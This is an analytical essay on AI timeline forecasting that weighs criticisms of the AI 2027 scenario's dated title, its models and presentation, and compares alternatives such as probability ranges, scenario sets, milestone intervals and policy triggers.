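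The argument that the medians carry little information is that they depend heavily on personal judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see the same data, yet their medians for TED-AI were still about four years apart in April 2026. Lifland agreed with a reader in August that their failure to converge was somewhat concerning. He explains in AI Futures Project that they give the model different inputs for the Automated Coder. Outside the model, he thinks their biggest difference is probably their intuition about where coding agents are heading. Another forecaster commented on AI Futures Project's April post that their own dates fell between the two men's, then checked the numbers and found they were close to Lifland's on both milestones. The forecaster admitted that these views were not very stable.

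Most of the delay in 2025 came from repairing the model, so it is evidence that the original dates were less reliable than they looked. In 2026 the dates moved earlier, mostly because of new measurements, which are a good reason to revise a forecast, though the latest change relies heavily on one report with its main evidence removed. Readers can tell these two kinds of revision apart only when forecasters say how much of the change came from new data, from corrections and from judgement. The project did this in detail for December 2025, when its dates moved later, but much less fully when they then moved earlier.

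## Whether forecasters should name a year

In November 2025, seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project added its note about the authors' most likely year to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". By then the story had reached many people who don't read forecasting appendices. Almost a million people had visited the website in its first few weeks.

Some critics think the forecast itself was poor. Others object to how it was presented, and they could be right even if every probability behind the story was sound. The title misleads if most readers take it as a prediction, though 16% may be a good estimate of the chance for 2027. A more careful title would answer only the second objection, because it would not fix a bad model.

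### Precision and lost caveats

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, criticises the charts and neat story of *AI 2027*. She complains that the forecasters draw one line on a chart and explain that the error bars are wide only after they have anchored the reader to the line. If the error bars would cover the entire plot, she asks, why not draw a completely different line?

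AI 2027 calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. It also warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. But readers see the year in the title, and they have to open boxes on the page to see most of these warnings.

Press coverage gives some idea of what people remember. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described *AI 2027* as a report "predicting dire outcomes". Semafor called it a gloomy prediction that humanity won't survive if AI progress continues unchecked. Neither outlet mentioned that the authors thought a later date more likely than not. Both correctly described the group's next scenario as a proposal, so their journalists could tell a recommendation from a forecast, but they didn't distinguish a future that could happen from one that the authors expected.

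Two descriptions by journalists don't show how common this misreading is. Changing the question format shifted AI researchers' answers by 17 years, which is stronger evidence that presentation matters, though those researchers were giving forecasts, not reading them. Researchers could test the title's effect by randomly assigning readers the same story with or without a year on the cover, then asking how likely they think superintelligence is by the end of 2027.

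In one forum discussion, a commenter argued that authors always list a dozen caveats and readers always ignore them. Another replied that what readers ignore depends on how authors communicate, and that a title such as "AI2027-2047" would make the uncertainty harder to overlook. He thought even that range would understate the uncertainty, because the 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were more than 100 years apart in both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts.

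AI 2027 takes place almost entirely in one year, so a range of years would have been an awkward title, but a subtitle could have given the odds with little harm to the story. Lifland later said that the story was at roughly the 80th percentile of his expectations for speed, which means he saw about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

titotal has a deeper objection, which no subtitle would answer. On this view, nobody understands AI well enough to make yearly forecasts at all, and attempting them will only "cement overconfidence". titotal declined to offer an alternative model for this reason. Sarma and colleagues reach a milder version of the same conclusion. They rate specific timeline predictions "Low" for robustness, and rate trends in computing power, investment and the direction of forecasts "High".

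I would distinguish naming a single year from giving that year a probability. A forecast is falsely precise when it replaces the whole distribution with its most likely year. Giving 2027 a 16% chance doesn't claim much precision, since it leaves 84% for all other outcomes. Someone who says "probably in the 2030s" has also given 2027 a low probability, without stating the number.

### The authority of equations

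*AI 2027* came with five appendices, many graphs and public code for its simulations. According to titotal, so many people may have taken it seriously because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. The forecasters had guessed many of the most important inputs, but a casual reader could easily assume that the dates came from data. titotal accepts "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but objects when people present them as rigorous research or base life decisions on them.

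For example, one graph plotted time horizons on a curve that rose to the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027. When METR's results for new OpenAI models landed close to the curve, Kokotajlo and Alexander cited them as support for their prediction. But the curve did not come from the forecasting model. AI Futures Project explains that Lifland had drawn a simplified version to match the story and ran out of time to replace it. Lifland also meant each doubling of the horizon to be 15% faster than the last, but a bug in the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm.

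The group apologised and added that the mistake had made its case look weaker. Its real model predicted shorter horizons for 2025 than the curve did, so the new results would have looked even more impressive beside the model's predictions. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that the group chose the curve to flatter its forecast, but it doesn't address titotal's complaint that readers thought they were looking at a model's prediction.

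The group's main defence is that without a model, forecasters have only intuition, and that intuition combined with a model is better. Explicit models also let people find each other's mistakes. Kokotajlo once disagreed with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and looked into its details. He found that Sanders's median for the computation needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. The two could then discuss that number, which they couldn't have done if Sanders had given only a date. Similarly, titotal could find errors in the *AI 2027* model because its code was public.

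The same equations can therefore help a specialist and mislead a casual reader, so labelling is important. The group has conceded a good deal on this point. It added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add one because he feared that readers unused to this kind of forecasting would dismiss the work as useless, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. He also said the group had expected far fewer readers. It had spent more time trying to attract an audience than thinking about what would happen if it got a large one.

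People still disagree about the value of the models, even when they are labelled correctly. Lifland considers them among the best available. One reader replied that this is a poor defence, because a forecast can be better than all its rivals and still be too weak to rely on. Lifland accepted that absolute quality matters, but thought relative quality should count heavily in deciding whether to publish. That seems right to me, because publishing a flawed model gives others something to improve, but relative quality is a weaker reason to change one's career.

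Another reader argued, more modestly, that the forecasters had used the models only to check that their existing beliefs didn't contradict known trends. But agreement with past trends rules out very little, since titotal's six curves all arguably fit METR's data and gave dates ranging from 2026 to never.

### What happens if 2027 passes

One critic of *AI 2027* feared that if the events in the story hadn't happened by 2028, people might take AI safety no more seriously than they took the supposed 2012 apocalypse in 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern. He thought the group should probably have made its uncertainty clearer, or taken the time to move the story later once Kokotajlo's median had changed to 2028.

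How much a missed date should damage the authors' credibility depends on the probability they gave it. A miss is weak evidence against someone who gave the date about a 20% chance, which is roughly what Lifland had in mind. If the authors had given the events of the story a 90% chance, a miss would be almost ten times as likely under a rival forecast of 2% (98% against 10%). A reader who mistakes the title for a confident prediction will judge the authors as if they had said 90%, and most of the harm to their credibility would then come from the presentation.

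The forecasters may also be lucky with the year. By November 2026 they expected AI to surpass the best human researchers during 2027, though they did not expect everything else in the story to happen on time.

A forecaster who never names a date avoids this risk but can't build a record. The AI Futures Project argues that concrete predictions, and public disagreement with them, make it possible to see years later who was right. Kokotajlo's reputation is an example. In August 2021 he predicted that AI companies would spend $100 million on a single training run and that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, would become important. Because his story was specific, readers could notice what he got right, and they had a reason to take his next one seriously.

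Huang's interviewer in Reboot doubts that specific stories are so easy to refute. If an event predicted for a certain month didn't happen, she expects the authors would say the general trend was still right. She also points out that anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right, and that a forecaster can cancel out old mistakes with new ones. For example, a forecaster looks underconfident if nine out of ten events rated at 70% have happened. The forecaster could then give a 70% chance to three events that are nearly certain not to happen. When they don't, the record becomes nine out of 13, or 69%, which looks almost perfect.

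This is a reason to look at individual predictions as well as averages. It is less convincing as a criticism of the AI Futures Project, which published its misses and calculated how far events had fallen behind its scenario, something a vaguer forecast would have made impossible.

### Whether a forecast can cause a race

Sarma and colleagues argue that AI forecasts can change what they predict. An early date can attract investors and researchers, which may speed up development, while a late one can make people complacent. Their example is Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its plans, and companies expected to lose to their competitors if they fell behind it.

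Huang objects that *AI 2027* makes the future feel like something that happens to people, when she wants them to see it as something they construct. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the story depressing and discouraging. She argues that it presents few points where a reader could intervene, and that the fate of humanity in it depends on whether a small committee votes 6–4 or 4–6. She would have preferred *AI 2027* to identify what drives AI progress and explain how people could change its direction.

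By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that the group didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said it would publish recommendations later, because they would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to fix things. Huang found this reasonable, but she thought he underrated his influence and wondered why the group hadn't waited until it could publish the recommendations with the story.

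It is hard to know how much *AI 2027* could have added to the race. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years before it came out, and their companies had commercial reasons to hurry. The story is more likely to have influenced people who weren't already racing, such as politicians. It could lead governments to spend more on AI if they fear losing the race, or to restrict AI if they fear the technology itself.

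Accuracy is an odd measure of success for a forecast that can influence the outcome. The front page of *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as the goal, but also expresses the hope of helping people steer towards a better future. The forecast will look wrong if its warning persuades governments to slow down, and better than it should if the warning makes the race worse.

A forecast of "probably within five years" could alarm a government or excite an investor just as much as one that names an exact year. The objection therefore applies to publishing any forecast of powerful AI that people believe, including a correct one, and is a better argument for adding advice than for leaving out the date.

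### The date in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project published the promised recommendations in July 2026 as another scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that action, it would have arrived in 2030. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

The year in this title is therefore a target. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. In the plan, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI matches or beats top human experts. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan, though he considers every alternative worse.

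*AI 2040* answers much of Huang's complaint. It presents readers with a choice and what the authors think would follow from it. Its date could even be useful in the way Moore's Law was, by giving governments something to coordinate around. But its title resembles that of *AI 2027*, and the two use their years differently. Someone who saw only the titles could reasonably conclude that the group had moved its forecast from 2027 to 2040, even though its dates for powerful AI were getting earlier.

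### Why decisions need dates

The best argument for dated forecasts is that people already rely on them without noticing. In AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school. A law degree costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career, so it is worth less if AI will soon do most legal work. Someone who ignores AI as too speculative is still relying on a forecast, because they are acting as if it were far away, and so is someone who avoids every expensive commitment because the future is uncertain, since they are acting as if AI could be close.

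A made-up example shows how the decision depends on the probabilities. Suppose the degree takes three years, costs $250,000 in fees and lost pay, and then adds $30,000 a year to income until AI takes over the work. The example ignores interest.

| When AI takes over legal work | Gain or loss from the degree | Chance, later forecast | Chance, earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before graduation | −$250,000 | 10% | 40% |
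| 6 years after graduation | −$70,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 21 years after graduation | +$380,000 | 30% | 10% |
| Not within a 35-year career | +$800,000 | 40% | 10% |
| **Average result** | | **+$395,000** | **−$10,000** |

The student should probably go if the later forecast is right, despite a 10% chance of regretting it before graduation, but the degree isn't worth the money under the earlier one. The calculation needs a whole distribution rather than a single year, because a student who accepted the later forecast but planned only for the earliest date would give up an average gain of $395,000.

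titotal's advice is to choose plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that would backfire if the forecast turned out badly wrong. Lifland agrees but finds the advice hard to apply without numbers. If extreme uncertainty means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving during law school is 0.3%, and the student can ignore it. If it means giving some weight to the short timelines of people who run AI companies, the chance could easily be 10% or more. These are both ways of being very uncertain, and for some decisions they recommend opposite things.

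Someone who has no idea when AGI will arrive can't be confident that it won't arrive within three years. The AI Futures Project considers this the main lesson that many readers should take from *AI 2027*, and it is much easier to defend than a forecast of 2027. But it doesn't establish how likely an early arrival is, and most of the argument about the models is about that probability.

The authors also compare their work to war games. American officers play out a Chinese attack on Taiwan without knowing whether or when one will happen, because the exercise can reveal problems they hadn't considered. Sarma and colleagues make the same comparison. Defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how probable it is, and even an unlikely event can deserve a plan.

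A game or story of this kind needs a date because many of its details depend on one. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading company is about six months behind the best American one. If the same events took place in 2037, the balance between the two countries and the governments in charge could be completely different. Without a year, the scenario would lose much of what its authors wanted readers to examine.

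The comparison with war games is a better argument for writing a dated scenario than for presenting a single one to a million people, because the players in a war game know that it is an exercise and can play it again with different assumptions. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises of its own before publication, but most of the public saw only the finished story.

### How much to spend on the early years

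Many people conclude that governments should plan for powerful AI to arrive in the early 2030s, because the damage could be severe if it arrives then and nobody has prepared. If it arrives in 2050 instead, an early start may have wasted only some money and attention.

Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument but think it can justify almost any amount of precaution. Premature rules could burden small companies, concentrate power in a few large ones and prevent useful research. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and hard to measure.

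They recommend sorting policies by how much they depend on the date. Expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it is close, and waiting to see how workers fare makes sense mainly if it is further off. Sorting policies this way answers the planning objection better than ignoring dates or choosing one.

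The claim that the choice between 2027 and 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence" is less convincing. It was written in early 2026, when 2027 was a year away and 2030 was four. A government that needs three years to build a testing laboratory could finish before 2030 but not before 2027. The difference matters a great deal when deciding what to start first, even if it matters little for a policy that will run for decades.

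### Ranges and sets of scenarios

The simplest alternative to a year is a probability range. It shows how uncertain the forecaster is and gives someone like the law student the information needed to decide. But ranges in this field are so wide that readers may find them useless. Lifland's December 2025 range for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. A range also leaves out how one event leads to another, which people write scenarios to explain.

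Another option is to publish several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts this approach with Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which followed a single path. It cites Shell's energy scenarios and the social and economic futures used by climate researchers as examples of the approach. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for AI, including some in which capabilities plateau.

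They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, in which researchers list the most important uncertainties and a few possible values for each. Six uncertainties with three values each would give 3⁶, or 729, combinations. Researchers discard the contradictory combinations and choose a handful that differ in useful ways. Because they start from the uncertainties, they are less likely to overlook a future that doesn't fit their expectations.

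Publishing several scenarios makes it much harder to mistake one for a prediction, but readers don't learn which is most likely unless the authors add probabilities. A finance minister given five scenarios without probabilities may treat them as equally likely, or choose the middle one because it seems moderate. Each scenario also tends to be less detailed, since writing one as thorough as *AI 2027* took a whole team many months.

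The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes several versions of the world in 2030 and compares them on six measures, including AI capability, job displacement and international cooperation. The scenarios allow for different amounts of progress by that year, so the report can include the details that a date makes possible without suggesting that a particular milestone will arrive on time. Its weakness is that it leaves out anything after 2030, even if it needs preparation now.

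The AI Futures Project offered prizes for alternative scenarios to *AI 2027*. titotal responded with the story *Slopworld*, but specified that it wasn't a forecast. The group praised the story but noted that titotal didn't stand by it as firmly as the group stood by *AI 2027*. Sets of scenarios often have the same problem, because authors who don't say how likely a scenario is can hardly be held accountable if it turns out wrong.

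### Intervals between milestones

A forecaster could also predict only the time between events, for example that superintelligence will follow a superhuman coder within a year. Every date in *AI 2027* could be rewritten as a number of months after the coder appears. If the coder arrived in 2031, the later part of the story would still be relevant, and nobody would have to explain why the coder had not arrived in 2027.

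Forecasting the intervals between milestones instead of their dates would suit the part of the story the authors care about most, but it doesn't tell anyone when to begin preparing. Intervals can also be as uncertain as dates. The authors, for example, give a fivefold margin in either direction for the events of 2027. And nobody can test the forecast until the first milestone arrives, when there may be little chance to use the answer.

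### Triggers

Policymakers could instead act when a particular capability is observed. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes late dates once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or has automated more than half of AI research. This approach works in whatever year the capability arrives, so it avoids the main problem with planning for 2027.

It also fits the views of people who expect AI to change society slowly. Sarma and colleagues cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, for the view that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy. For economic policy, the date when AI can do a job would then matter less than the date when employers use it for that job. Governments could watch wages and unemployment and respond to changes. Sarma and colleagues also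 cite the two for the point that a dangerous capability's effect on security depends on practical obstacles to using it, but they still recommend preparing for the earlier plausible dates in security, because responding after the damage would be too late.

A trigger still has to leave enough time to act, and estimating how much it leaves requires a forecast. Suppose the trigger is an 80% time horizon of two working weeks (80 hours) and the milestone is a horizon of one work year (2,000 hours). The milestone is 25 times as long as the trigger, or about 4.6 doublings away.

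| Doubling time | Warning before the milestone |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 14 months |
| 4 months | 19 months |
| 7 months | 33 months |

If the government needed three years to prepare, this trigger would be too late at all three speeds. An earlier trigger would give more warning but also more false alarms, because progress might stall afterwards.

The other suggested trigger depends on how much of AI companies' research AI has automated. The companies hold the best data on this and keep most of it private, so a government might not learn that the trigger had been met unless they agreed to share the data.

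Sarma and colleagues are inconsistent about how firm triggers should be. They recommend explicit triggers in their summary but warn in a later chapter against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. They note there that AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers designed to last for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, and when AI crosses it, they argue about what it means.

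The warning is a good reason not to automate the response, but a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A government could commit to a review within a fixed time of the trigger, without deciding the outcome in advance. It would also have to start the slow work before any trigger. Sarma and colleagues give the example of unemployment insurance and retraining, which a government can expand after job losses only if it has already spent years building the systems that deliver them.
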